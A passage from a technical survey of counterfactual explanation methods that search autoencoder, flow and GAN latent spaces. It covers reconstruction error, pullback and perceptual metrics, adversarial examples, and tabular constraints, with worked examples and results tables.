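It then makes a heat map from the largest absolute difference at each pixel between any decoded image and the decoded original, D(z0). Dombrowski and colleagues also calculate differences from the decoded original when they use a VAE or a GAN.

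Comparing the counterfactual with the input's reconstruction isolates the change made by the search, but it explains a different input. In the worked example, the user learns how the reconstruction, (1.2, 1.6), would have to change, rather than the input, (2, 1). The original classifier gives the two points similar probabilities, 0.67 and 0.71, so the explanation may still be useful. It is not useful with the score x₁ − x₂, because that score puts the reconstruction in class B, and the user wants to know why the input belongs to class A.

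### Adding the change to the input

Another repair applies the search's change to the original input:

x' = x + D(z') − D(z0)

In the worked example, this gives (2 − 0.3, 1 − 0.4) = (1.7, 0.6). Both features now fall, as intended. But their sum is 2.3, above the original classifier's boundary at 2.1, so the corrected point no longer changes the class. The decoded point crossed the boundary partly because reconstruction had already lowered the sum from 3 to 2.8.

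The search therefore has to classify the corrected candidate x + D(z) − D(z0) at every step instead of D(z). The corrected candidate's features sum to 1.4z + 0.2, which reaches 2.1 at about z = 1.36, and the counterfactual is (1.61, 0.49). The correction takes one extra addition per step and works with any of the search methods, including those that need only the classifier's outputs. At z = z0 the candidate equals x, so the search always starts in the class of x.

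*DNAEdit* (2025) uses a similar correction to edit images with a generative model. It stores the offset between the original and the reconstruction at each step and adds it back. If there is no edit, this restores the source image exactly.

The disadvantage is that the decoder no longer produces the final result, so nothing keeps that result near the data manifold. The point (1.61, 0.49) is as far from the line as x was. In an image, the correction can leave traces of what the search tried to remove. If the autoencoder reconstructs a white pixel of value 1 as 0.7 and the search turns it black (0), the corrected value is 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3, which leaves a faint grey mark where the stroke was.

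The correction also cannot supply information that the code lacks. With the score x₁ − x₂, the search would reach the boundary only by moving from z = 2 to z = 7, well outside the data's range of 0 to 3. It would return (5, 5), which more than doubles both features to close a gap of 1 between them. This result is useless as advice, but it shows that moving along the line hardly affects this classifier.

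Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, keep the missing information in a second code instead. Their method edits an image's representation in a large pretrained vision model. The decoder then combines the edited representation with the second code, which comes from inverting the decoder on the original image, to produce the new image. This is meant to preserve everything the edit did not touch.

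Other image methods restore the original pixels outside an edited region or tune the decoder to each input. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies VAE reconstruction as one of two reasons latent searches have produced less faithful image counterfactuals than searches on pixels.

### Invertible decoders

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network, so it can serve as a decoder whose exact inverse is the encoder. This means D(E(x)) = x for every input, so the reconstruction error is zero and the whole reported change comes from the search. If the function and its inverse are both smooth, it is called a diffeomorphism. *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021) introduced gradient searches with such a decoder, and the 2024 paper extended them.

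Training a flow means maximising the probability density that it assigns to real data,

q(x) = p(z) · |det ∂z/∂x|, with z = E(x)

where p is a simple density such as a Gaussian. The determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around x.

An invertible function needs as many numbers in the code as in the input, so a flow has no bottleneck to keep the search on the data manifold. It relies on unequal step lengths instead. A small step of size η along the gradient in z changes the decoded input by

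η · J Jᵀ ∇f

where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. In a well-trained flow, moving the code has little effect in directions where the data vary little, so the product J Jᵀ shrinks any part of the gradient that points off the manifold.

For the worked example, take data that scatter around the line instead of lying exactly on it, and a flow with two code numbers:

D(z₁, z₂) = z₁ · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 · z₂ · (0.8, −0.6)

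The input (2, 1) has the code (2, 2), which decodes to exactly (2, 1). With the original classifier, the gradient search moves mostly along the line and ends at about (1.60, 0.50), so both features fall. With the score x₁ − x₂, the search moves mostly across the line and reaches the boundary at about (1.70, 1.70). The flow can be used to explain both classifiers because it keeps the information each one uses.

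Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space, where they could calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance was 2.34 for gradient ascent on the inputs and 0.01 for gradient ascent on the flow's codes. They also proved that the steps stay on the manifold when the data are concentrated near it and the flow fits them well. Their corresponding result for autoencoders needs the stronger assumption that the decoder can produce all of the data.

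Because a flow reconstructs its input exactly, the input-distance term from REVISE starts at zero instead of at the reconstruction error. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried the term on photographs of faces, the counterfactuals were more similar to the originals, but a separately trained classifier assigned them to the new class less often, and the search took longer. Exact reconstruction therefore does not determine how far a search should go or prevent it from altering features unrelated to the class.

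The main drawback of a flow is that every layer has as many numbers as the input, about 3.1 million for a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which takes a lot of memory. Dombrowski and colleagues switched to a GAN at that resolution and accepted the error that came with it. The long code also hinders searches that rely on sampling. A search that tests perturbed codes took a median of 15 minutes per image on their flow for faces and succeeded for 438 of 500 images.

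Tables have far fewer features, so memory is less of an obstacle. *CeFlow* (2023) applies flows to tabular data and suggests that its counterfactuals are more stable probably because flows represent the input exactly, though flows also differ from VAEs in other ways. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow to find counterfactuals that remain plausible and valid across an ensemble of classifiers.

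### Training the autoencoder to preserve the prediction

An autoencoder with a bottleneck has to discard something, but training can influence what it discards. Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *CF-OPT*, add a term to the VAE loss that compares the model's outputs before and after reconstruction:

(VAE loss) + α · ‖f(x) − f(D(z))‖²

Ordinary VAE training does not use the model that the counterfactuals will explain. An added loss term puts a larger penalty on reconstruction errors that change that model's output than on errors of the same size that do not.

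The test used shortest-path problems rather than ordinary classification. The inputs were 96 by 96 pixel colour maps from the game Warcraft. A neural network predicted a weight for crossing each area, and a solver found the path with the lowest total weight from the top left corner to the bottom right. A counterfactual was an altered map on which a different path was best. The VAE compressed each map's 27,648 values into 64.

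To find out whether reconstruction disturbed the decision, they took the best path on the original map and calculated its extra cost on the reconstructed one:

(cost of the original path − cost of the cheapest path) / cost of the cheapest path

Both costs use the network's predictions for the reconstructed map. Over 1,000 test maps, this figure fell clearly as α rose. The ordinary reconstruction error also fell for α up to 2, so on these maps preserving the output did not make the images worse. In 50 searches per setting, VAEs with α of at least 0.5 produced significantly better counterfactuals, scored by distance from the input and the plausibility of their codes.

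In a related test, Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues confirmed that pixel error is a poor guide to the model's output. They compared 40 counterfactuals from a plain pixel search, which were adversarial, with 40 from a latent search. The extra path cost after reconstruction separated the two groups better than pixel error did. A VAE tends to remove adversarial perturbations, which changes the pixels very little but can change the path considerably.

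*Explaining in Style* (2021) had already trained an image generator in a similar way, by penalising the difference between the classifier's outputs for the generated and original images. The penalty was added because a GAN trained only on images may never learn the visual details a classifier depends on, and then cannot be used to explain that classifier.

Such training ties the autoencoder to one classifier and requires that classifier's gradients. C-CHVAE avoids both restrictions. The autoencoder may also discard information the classifier doesn't use. The generator in *GLANCE* (2022) learns from the classifier's internal features, so its reconstructions reflect the classifier's representation of an image rather than the original image. The decoder might also learn to preserve the classifier's output through faint patterns that only the classifier detects, which would satisfy the extra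 term without restoring any visible detail.

Preserving the prediction does not remove the reconstruction error from the reported change either. If the encoder in the worked example returned 2.14 instead of 2 for the input (2, 1), the decoder would output (1.29, 1.71). These features also add up to 3, so the original classifier's prediction would not change. The squared reconstruction error would rise only from 1 to 1.02. The search would still end at z' = 1.5, and the user would still see the second feature rise by 0.2.

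## Measuring distance in the latent space

Plain latent gradient descent treats equal steps between codes as equal changes, and C-CHVAE treats all codes at the same distance from z0 as equally close, regardless of how the decoder maps them to data. A search for a small change in the data needs a distance measure that accounts for the decoder.

### The pullback metric

Take a decoder with a one-number code and two features, D(z) = (z, z²), whose outputs lie on a parabola. Its derivative is (1, 2z), so a small step dz moves the output by a distance of about

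√(1 + 4z²) · |dz|

At z = 0 the square root is 1, so a step of 0.1 in z changes the output by about 0.1. At z = 2 it is √17, or about 4.12, so the same step changes the output by about 0.41. Moving the code from 0 to 1 moves the output 1.48 units along the parabola, while moving it from 1 to 2 moves the output 3.17 units.

With a longer code, a small step dz changes the output by J dz, where J(z) is again the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. The squared length of that change is

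‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ (JᵀJ) dz

The matrix M(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z) is the pullback metric, which measures a small step in the latent space by how far the decoded point moves. For the parabola, it is 1 + 4z². Adding up √(dzᵀ M dz) over the small steps of a latent path gives the length of the decoded path, and a geodesic is a path between two points that minimizes this length.

The metric can also correct the direction of a search. Suppose D(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 10z₂) and the classifier's score rises equally with both features. The gradient with respect to the code is (1, 10), because the decoder multiplies z₂ by 10. A step along this gradient changes the second feature 100 times as much as the first, although the classifier weights them equally. Here M has 1 and 100 on its diagonal. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of M gives (1, 0.1), and a step in that direction changes both features equally.

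A step along M⁻¹ times the latent gradient moves the output along J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, which is the classifier's gradient projected onto the directions the decoder can produce. An invertible flow can produce every direction, so using this metric would turn the search back into gradient descent on the raw features. To keep a search near real data, the metric also needs information about where the data are.

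### Riemannian latent descent

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues add this information in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*. Their VAE decoder outputs a standard deviation s(z) for each feature as well as the usual output D(z), so a decoded example is D(z) + s(z) · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Averaging the squared length of a change over the noise gives

M(z) = J_DᵀJ_D + J_sᵀJ_s

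where J_D and J_s contain the derivatives of D and s. They build s from a network that makes it small near the codes of training examples and large elsewhere. At the edge of the data s rises steeply, which makes steps outwards expensive. If a step in some direction changes D at a rate of 1 and s at a rate of 3, the metric there is 10 instead of 1.

The search repeats

r = M(z)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(f(D(z)), y'), then z ← z − η · r / ‖r‖

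Dividing by ‖r‖ stops the search from stalling where M is very large. It also gives every step the same length η in the latent space, so the metric affects only the step's direction. When the code is a single number, as it is for the parabola, there are only two directions and the metric would make no difference.

A variant measures a change in x by how much it changes h(x), the features in the last hidden layer of the classifier being explained. This replaces J_DᵀJ_D with J_DᵀJ_hᵀJ_hJ_D and alters the other term in the same way. Pegios and colleagues expect the measured length of a step to be large near the decision boundary and small elsewhere.

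On an artificial surface with a hole in it, ordinary gradient searches with either a VAE or a flow went through the hole, while the Riemannian searches avoided it. Pegios and colleagues then explained 7,859 predictions of low income on the Adult data, using latent codes of five numbers. The table gives averages for the valid counterfactuals. The distance term comes from REVISE.

| Search | Steps | Distance to nearest training example | Distance from input | Flip rate |
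|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 99% |
| Ordinary, with distance term | 50 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 99% |
| Riemannian | 50 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Riemannian | 100 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 96% |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 100 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 95% |

The fixed number of steps exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary search reaches the new class sooner and then keeps going. The 50-step Riemannian averages also leave out the 30% of people whose predictions did not change, who were probably the hardest cases. A fairer comparison uses the first code on each path that reaches a given confidence. In that comparison, the Riemannian counterfactuals on Adult were still closer to the data and the input, though they took more steps to find.

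The gain was smaller on the Give Me Some Credit data. After 100 steps, the ordinary search had a distance to the nearest training example of 0.026 and a flip rate of 100%, compared with 0.021 and 92% for the Riemannian search. The classifier-feature variant had to move further from the input than the plain Riemannian search to reach the same confidence.

The method depends on s(z) reliably indicating where the data are, but existing ways of estimating s(z) work only for short codes. Calculating J also takes a lot of computation when the decoder is large.

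### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Staying near the data is also meant to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences in practice. Adversarial attacks produce unrealistic images, and they use distances that spread the change over many features.

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) rejects both distinctions. Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing one pixel, the sparsest possible change, but that change explains nothing. They have also fooled classifiers with photographs of printed adversarial images, taken with cheap cameras, so such images can exist in the world. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the features mean. An applicant understands a change in income, but a change in pixel 412 has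 no meaning by itself.

A change to meaningful features can still be an attack. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an applicant who obtains a loan by listing two more pets than they own. Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals mainly by the true label, since an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. If the smallest change that makes the classifier label a 3 as a 9 produces a real 9, the new image explains the decision and is classified correctly.

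This criterion is easy to apply when people can look at the result and name its class. It is harder to apply to an altered loan application, because there may be no real borrower with those features whose repayment could be checked.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. For a linear score w · x + b with its boundary at zero, the smallest Euclidean change that reaches the boundary is

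−(w · x + b) · w / ‖w‖²

The DeepFool attack takes exactly this step, and the method of Wachter and colleagues can reach the same point if it uses a squared distance and suitable settings.

Pawelczyk and Joshi, who had earlier worked on C-CHVAE and REVISE, helped prove that C-CHVAE has the same objective as an existing method, the natural adversarial attack, if both use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed. Both methods look for the code closest to z0 that decodes to an input of a different class.

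On two tabular datasets, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them. C-CHVAE's rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 with those from the latent attack and 0.63 to 0.86 with those from two attacks on raw features. This is good evidence that C-CHVAE and the latent attack make similar changes. By Freiesleben's criterion, this similarity does not make the results adversarial, because that depends on whether the classifier classifies them correctly.

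### Realistic images that still fool the classifier

A classifier can be wrong about realistic images too, and a latent search may find those errors. For example, the search might thicken the strokes of a 5 until the classifier labels it a 6, though the result may still be an ordinary 5 in heavy handwriting. This image lies on the data manifold and the classifier gives it the target label, but it doesn't show what a 6 looks like.

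In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered input that the classifier assigns to a new class although the original class is still the most probable true one. To find these examples, they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, then looked for the code change that most increased the classifier's loss, moving each number in the code by at most 0.3. A decoder trained only on fives should produce only fives, so if the classifier labels its output a six, the classifier is probably wrong.

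These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones. Stutz, Hein and Schiele regard them as generalisation errors, the kind a classifier makes on unfamiliar test images. A counterfactual search normally uses one decoder for all classes, so its objective does not distinguish a heavy 5 misclassified as a 6 from a real 6.

*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem in the embeddings of pretrained networks, without decoding them. Some searches changed the prediction but ended far from any examples of the target class. Accuracy was also a poor guide to how easily predictions changed. On MNIST, classifiers built on two different networks differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in flip rate.

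### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that the right metric can separate explanations from attacks after all. For images, they object to both metrics of Pegios and colleagues because pixel distance poorly matches what people see and attacks can easily manipulate an ordinary classifier's features. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), instead takes its features from a robust network, which is trained on images that an attack has altered to mislead it and so learns to rely less on patterns that tiny perturbations can change.

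Let hₖ(x) be the features in layer k of the robust network. The metric on images is a weighted sum over several layers,

G(x) = Σₖ wₖ · J_hₖᵀ J_hₖ

where wₖ is 1 divided by the number of features in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate. Pulling it back through the decoder gives M(z) = J_Dᵀ G(D(z)) J_D. A latent step is now long if it changes what the robust network detects.

PCG optimises a whole path of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T, not just one code. The path starts at the encoded input and initially ends at the code of a real image from the target class, such as a dog when the input is a cat. Its energy is

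(T/2) · Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ · ‖hₖ(D(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(D(zᵢ))‖²

Squaring the differences favours gradual change. If a feature has to change by 10 over ten steps, changing by 1 at each step adds a total of 10 to the sum of squares, while changing by 10 in a single step adds 100. The formula uses only the features of decoded images, so the method doesn't have to compute or invert M.

The search has two phases.

1. Place the intermediate codes on a straight line between the two ends. Keep both ends fixed and take 200 gradient steps to lower the energy, which bends the line towards a geodesic.
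2. Release the target end and take 300 more steps to minimise the energy plus λ · ℓ(f(D(z_T)), y'). Start with λ = 0.0001 and multiply it by five every 50 steps, so that the classifier's decision gradually matters more.

Lowering the energy pulls the free end towards the input. Every 50 steps in the second phase, PCG also re-anchors the path. From the codes on the path that already decode to the target class, it picks the one closest to the input under the robust metric and makes it the new end. If the classifier labels the images along a path cat, cat, dog, dog, dog, the path now stops at the third image. PCG then adds midpoints to restore the original number of codes and continues. Decoding the last code on the final path gives the counterfactual.

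### Results on animals, faces and leaves

Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals (AFHQ), faces (FFHQ), and healthy and diseased leaves (PlantVillage). The decoder was the StyleGAN2 generator, with an encoder trained afterwards. The classifiers were ordinary VGG-19 networks. All methods started from the same latent code and ran for 500 steps.

The baselines were REVISE, latent descent without a distance term, and both searches of Pegios and colleagues. A GAN generator has no s(z), so the Riemannian baselines ran without the uncertainty term that penalized leaving the data. We can therefore infer little about the original VAE version from their results here.

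The next table compares pixel distance with distance in the features of a robust network. Lower is better.

| Method | Animals: pixel | Animals: robust | Faces: pixel | Faces: robust | Leaves: pixel | Leaves: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.32 | 2.78 | 0.38 | 2.87 |
| Latent descent | 1.49 | 2.90 | 0.96 | 2.86 | 0.94 | 3.01 |
| Riemannian | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.84 | 2.41 | 0.82 | 2.28 |
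| Riemannian, classifier features | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.93 | 2.11 | 0.86 | 2.03 |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

REVISE made the smallest pixel changes on all three datasets, as expected from its objective, but its images in the published examples still look like the original class. PCG's changes were several times smaller when measured in robust features.

For the animal images, Zaher and colleagues also measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and a version of it that uses a robust network. Their semantic margin compares a counterfactual's distance to the nearest training images of other classes with its distance to the nearest images of the target class. The margin is positive when the target class is closer.

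| Method | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Latent descent | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Riemannian | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

REVISE had the highest flip rate and the worst margin, which is expected of a search that fools the classifier. PCG's exact margin is uncertain because a separate comparison of robust networks gives 0.42 for the default version, but even that is far above the baselines' margins.

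The choice of target image mattered little. When Zaher and colleagues turned each cat into a dog 15 times, using a different target image each time, the results differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random pictures of dogs do. The schedule for λ mattered more. When λ grew from 0.0001, 95% of paths still ended in the target class, compared with only 37% when it stayed fixed at that value. With λ fixed at 4, 87% of paths did, but the perceptual change more than doubled.

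Generating one explanation took 3.4 minutes on a high-end GPU, compared with 1.6 minutes for latent descent and 5.7 minutes for the Riemannian search, which has to solve a system of equations involving M at every step.

### The robust network's idea of similarity

PCG measures distance using a robust network, separate from the classifier being explained. A change that has no effect on the robust network adds no distance, so the search can make it freely. A change that strongly affects the network adds a large distance, even if a person would consider the change trivial. The user therefore gets the smallest change as measured by this network, which may not be the one a person would judge smallest.

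Most of the evidence for PCG shares this idea of similarity, because the robust distance, the robust FID and the semantic margin all rely on robust networks. Zaher and colleagues scored the results with a different network from the one that guided the search, which prevents PCG from exploiting the quirks of a single model. This does not test whether similarity as measured by robust networks in general matches human judgment. The ordinary FID is more independent evidence, and it also favours PCG, though by a smaller margin (8.3 against 12.7 for the best baseline). Pixel distance favours REVISE. Ratings from people would be more direct evidence, but the experiments include none.

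Replacing the robust network with one of a different design, a vision transformer, raised the robust FID only from 7.1 to 8.3. But both networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with the same kind and strength of attack, so they may share blind spots. Zaher and colleagues trust the metric most when the robust network and the decoder cover roughly the same kinds of images. A network trained on everyday photographs might barely respond to a small lesion that a radiologist would notice at once on a chest X-ray.

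Pixel distance and classifier features also rest on assumptions about similarity, and they produced worse images in these tests. The greater difficulty is that an ordinary classifier may depend on fragile patterns to which a robust network is less sensitive. PCG can then return a convincing dog even though a faint change in the texture of the cat's fur might have been enough to change the prediction. When Zaher and colleagues ran plain latent descent on a robust classifier, the robust FID improved from 39.7 to 16.6 without any special metric, so whether a counterfactual looks right depends partly on whether the classifier relies on visible features.

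## Tabular data: categories, fixed features and sparsity

Values in a table row must follow stricter rules than pixels in an image, which can take almost any grey value. For example, a person either rents or owns a home, has made a whole number of late payments, and cannot become younger. A decoder that outputs real numbers can break all these rules, and correcting its output to follow them can reverse the classifier's decision.

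### From fractions to categories

Most classifiers receive a category as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the option that applies and a 0 for every other. If the options are renting, having a mortgage and owning outright, a tenant's vector is (1, 0, 0). A decoder trained with squared error treats these entries as ordinary numbers, so a code between a tenant's and an owner's decodes to fractions.

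Suppose a bank lends when the following score is positive:

0.1 · income + 0.05 · age − 0.5 · late payments + housing − 5

Income is in thousands of pounds. Housing adds 0 for renting, 1 for a mortgage and 2 for owning. The table shows a latent search for one refused applicant and the repairs made after it.

| Stage | Income | Age | Late payments | Housing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | £30,000 | 40 | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
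| Decoded result | £32,000 | 44 | 1.4 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | +0.4 |
| Housing rounded | £32,000 | 44 | 1.4 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.3 |
| Late payments rounded | £32,000 | 44 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.1 |
| Age restored | £32,000 | 40 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.3 |

The search stopped at a positive score, but 0.7 of that score came from fractional values for a mortgage and a house. When whole values replace these fractions, so that the row describes a possible person, the bank refuses the loan again.

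A search can avoid this by repairing every candidate before classifying it. In this example, the search would continue until the income passed £35,000 with one late payment. Methods that need only the classifier's outputs can repair candidates directly during the search, but a gradient search cannot, because rounding has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jumps.

Special output layers solve part of the problem. A softmax layer for each categorical column makes the fractions positive and makes them add up to 1, so they become probabilities, but the classifier still receives a mixture. *TABCF* uses a Gumbel-softmax layer, which turns the probabilities pᵢ into

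softmax( (log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ )

where gᵢ is random noise and the temperature τ controls how close the output is to a single category. The layer passes the classifier a true one-hot vector, with a 1 at the largest entry, but computes gradients as if it had passed the soft values. The search can therefore follow a gradient while the classifier sees only valid categories. The noise has a side effect. With the probabilities in the loan example, about 30% of draws would produce an owner and 60% a tenant, so the final check has to use the exact row that the user will see.

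According to *TABCF*, methods that handle categories by rounding or with an extra penalty tend to change mostly numerical features. Every small step changes a numerical feature such as income, but a category changes only when another category becomes the most probable.

Numerical columns also benefit from suitable output layers. *TABCF* applies a sigmoid, which keeps each value between the smallest and largest in the data. In C-CHVAE, Pawelczyk and colleagues give each column its own probability distribution: a log-normal for incomes, which must be positive, a Poisson for counts such as late payments, and a truncated normal or beta for values with fixed limits. A Poisson distribution covers only whole numbers, but its mean can be a fraction such as 1.4, so the method has to round the mean or draw a value from the distribution.

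### Conditioning on fixed features

Restoring the applicant's age after decoding corrects that column, but the other columns still come from a row the decoder produced for someone older. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a hypothetical 22-year-old without a degree whom a bank refuses credit. Raising this person's monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 might change the decision, but few people of that age and education earn so much. Reducing credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and increasing savings from $200 to $600 is more typical.

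C-CHVAE therefore divides a row into fixed features xₚ and free features x_f. The encoder receives both, but the decoder outputs only the free features, given the code and xₚ. Training maximises a lower bound on log p(x_f | xₚ), the log-probability of the free features given the fixed ones. The search changes the code, and the method combines the decoded free features with the original xₚ. A fixed feature such as age stays the same, but it influences the decoded values of free features such as income.

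The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the fixed features before training. If one applicant cannot move house and another cannot change jobs, each needs a different set of fixed features and so a different autoencoder.

### Why latent searches change many columns

A small step dz in the code changes column j by Jⱼ · dz, where Jⱼ is the row of the decoder's Jacobian for that column. In a typical neural network, nearly every entry of Jⱼ is nonzero, so changing one coordinate of the code changes nearly every numerical column.

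Changing several coordinates together helps only a little. A step dz leaves column j unchanged only if Jⱼ · dz = 0, and a nonzero step in a code of k numbers can generally satisfy at most k − 1 such equations. With 12 numerical columns and a five-number code, almost any step therefore changes at least eight columns. Categories and rounded counts can stay the same because small changes do not cross their thresholds.

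One remedy is a penalty on the changes in the decoded row. *TABCF* minimises

(class loss) + λ₁ · ‖x − D(z)‖₁ + λ₂ · ‖z0 − z‖₂

with both weights set to 1. The sum of absolute changes encourages sparsity, and the distance between codes keeps the search near its start. Using both distances gave closer and sparser counterfactuals than using one. Even so, the decoder may return an income of £30,012 instead of £30,000, which a strict count treats as a change.

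Resetting columns after the search removes such leftovers. As in the last step of growing spheres, the method restores the column that changed least, queries the classifier, and keeps the original value if the classifier still predicts the target class. Suppose the loan search returned an income of £41,000 and one late payment, for a score of 0.6. Restoring the second late payment lowers the score to 0.1, so the applicant needs only the higher income. With an income of £36,000, the same reset would lower the score from 0.1 to −0.4, so both changes would have to stay.

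This takes about one prediction per column and works with any black box, but it can make related columns inconsistent. For example, a reset could restore a client's largest monthly bill while leaving a higher value for the most recent bill.

Ashraf, Sabir and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Sparse Counterfactual Factors via Latent Adjustment for Survey-based Community Intervention*, make the changes in the original columns instead. They look for changes that would make one group of respondents to a transport survey resemble a group with a more favourable outcome. They use a latent space from matrix factorisation, rather than an autoencoder, to identify and compare the groups and to decide which survey questions to prioritise. For each question, their penalty takes the square root of the summed squared changes across respondents, then takes a weighted sum of these roots. Ignoring the weights,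 changing one question by 3 for one person and a different question by 4 for another gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. Changing the same question by those amounts gives √(9 + 16) = 5, so the penalty favours changing the same few questions across the whole group.

### Disentangled codes for regression

Another approach separates the information that affects the prediction from everything else. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) applies it to models that predict a number, such as a house price. These models have no class boundary to cross, so the user names a target value instead.

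Their encoder produces a code u, and their decoder reconstructs the row from u and the model's prediction ŷ. As in their Gaussian-mixture method, an extra network helps remove information about the prediction from u. Another network learns to tell reconstructions from real data, which pushes the decoder towards realistic rows. To explain a prediction, the method keeps u fixed, moves ŷ towards the target in small steps and decodes a row at each step. It stops when the model's prediction for the decoded row is within a set tolerance of the target.

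On house sales in King County, Washington, the method reached the requested price 91% of the time, compared with 71% for a latent gradient search, 68% for the prototype method and 85% for a learned policy. The prototype method and the policy were at a disadvantage because Zhao and colleagues had to divide the prices into 20 classes to use these two methods. The results for car prices are less trustworthy because, with one exception, the validity and time figures match those in the same researchers' Gaussian-mixture paper for turning ones into sevens, which suggests a mistake in one of the tables.

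Disentangling does not make the changes sparse. If a car's age and mileage both affect its price, moving ŷ changes both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity remains low and leave improving it to future work.

### VCNet and joint training

*VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier and a VAE together, and gives the decoder the class instead of a predicted number. An input first passes through layers that both models share. The classifier then outputs class probabilities p, which the VAE's encoder and decoder both receive as an extra input. Training minimises the VAE loss plus a weighted classification loss, without generating any counterfactuals.

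The decoder already receives the class, so the code mainly has to describe everything else. To produce a counterfactual, VCNet keeps the code and gives the decoder different class probabilities, which takes one pass through the network and no search. With two classes, it uses 1 for the opposite class and 0 for the original. With more, it swaps the two highest values, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

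Guyomard and colleagues also built a version for existing models, which trains the classifier first and the VAE afterwards. The table compares how often the two versions produced valid counterfactuals.

| Dataset | Rows | Joint training | VAE trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 100% | 84% |
| OULAD (online students) | 32,593 | 100% | 74% |
| HELOC (home loans) | 10,459 | 100% | 77% |
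| Student performance | 649 | 96% | 46% |
| Titanic | 891 | 92% | 38% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 100% | 59% |

Validity fell by 16 to 54 percentage points, with the largest falls on the three smallest datasets. Joint training did not noticeably reduce the classifier's accuracy. A bank that already uses another model therefore has two unattractive options. It can switch to VCNet, but VCNet's counterfactuals would not explain the old model's refusals. Or it can train a VAE for the old model, check each counterfactual and use another method when one fails.

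VCNet's counterfactuals were closer to real examples of the new class than those of CounterNet, an earlier method that also trains a classifier and generator together, on all six datasets. However, they were further from the input on five of the six. On the breast cancer dataset, the sum of absolute changes was 5.27 for VCNet and 1.51 for CounterNet. VCNet also cannot keep chosen features fixed, a limitation that Guyomard and colleagues leave to future work.

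### A Gaussian-process autoencoder

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data*, also train the classifier with the autoencoder, but they search the original columns. Their encoder first computes

φ(x) = √(2/S) · [cos(a₁·x + b₁), …, cos(a_S·x + b_S)]

with random numbers a and b that never change, then multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights. This approximates a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function, with far fewer trained weights than a typical neural network. The decoder has the same form, and a linear classifier works on the code.

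A separate model estimates the density p of codes in the training data. The search looks for the change δ that minimises

½‖δ‖² − β · log p(E(x + δ))

subject to x + δ lying on the decision boundary. The density term favours rows with common codes. Multiplying each update by 0 in the fixed columns keeps them exactly unchanged. The decoder influences the code during training but plays no part in the search, so the result contains no reconstruction error. The price is that the method explains only its own classifier.

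Keeping features fixed made the task harder for every method on the Adult dataset. With race and gender fixed, the new method produced valid counterfactuals 83% of the time, compared with 48% for feature descent, 47% for REVISE and 35% for C-CHVAE. C-CHVAE's original design guarantees that fixed features stay unchanged because it never decodes them, although Zhang and colleagues write that VAE-based methods such as C-CHVAE cannot guarantee this.

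### Dependencies between columns in RealAC

RealAC, the method of Arefeen and colleagues, trains a VAE to output counterfactuals and adds a loss for the relationships between columns. For each pair of features, it divides the values into bins and computes their mutual information,

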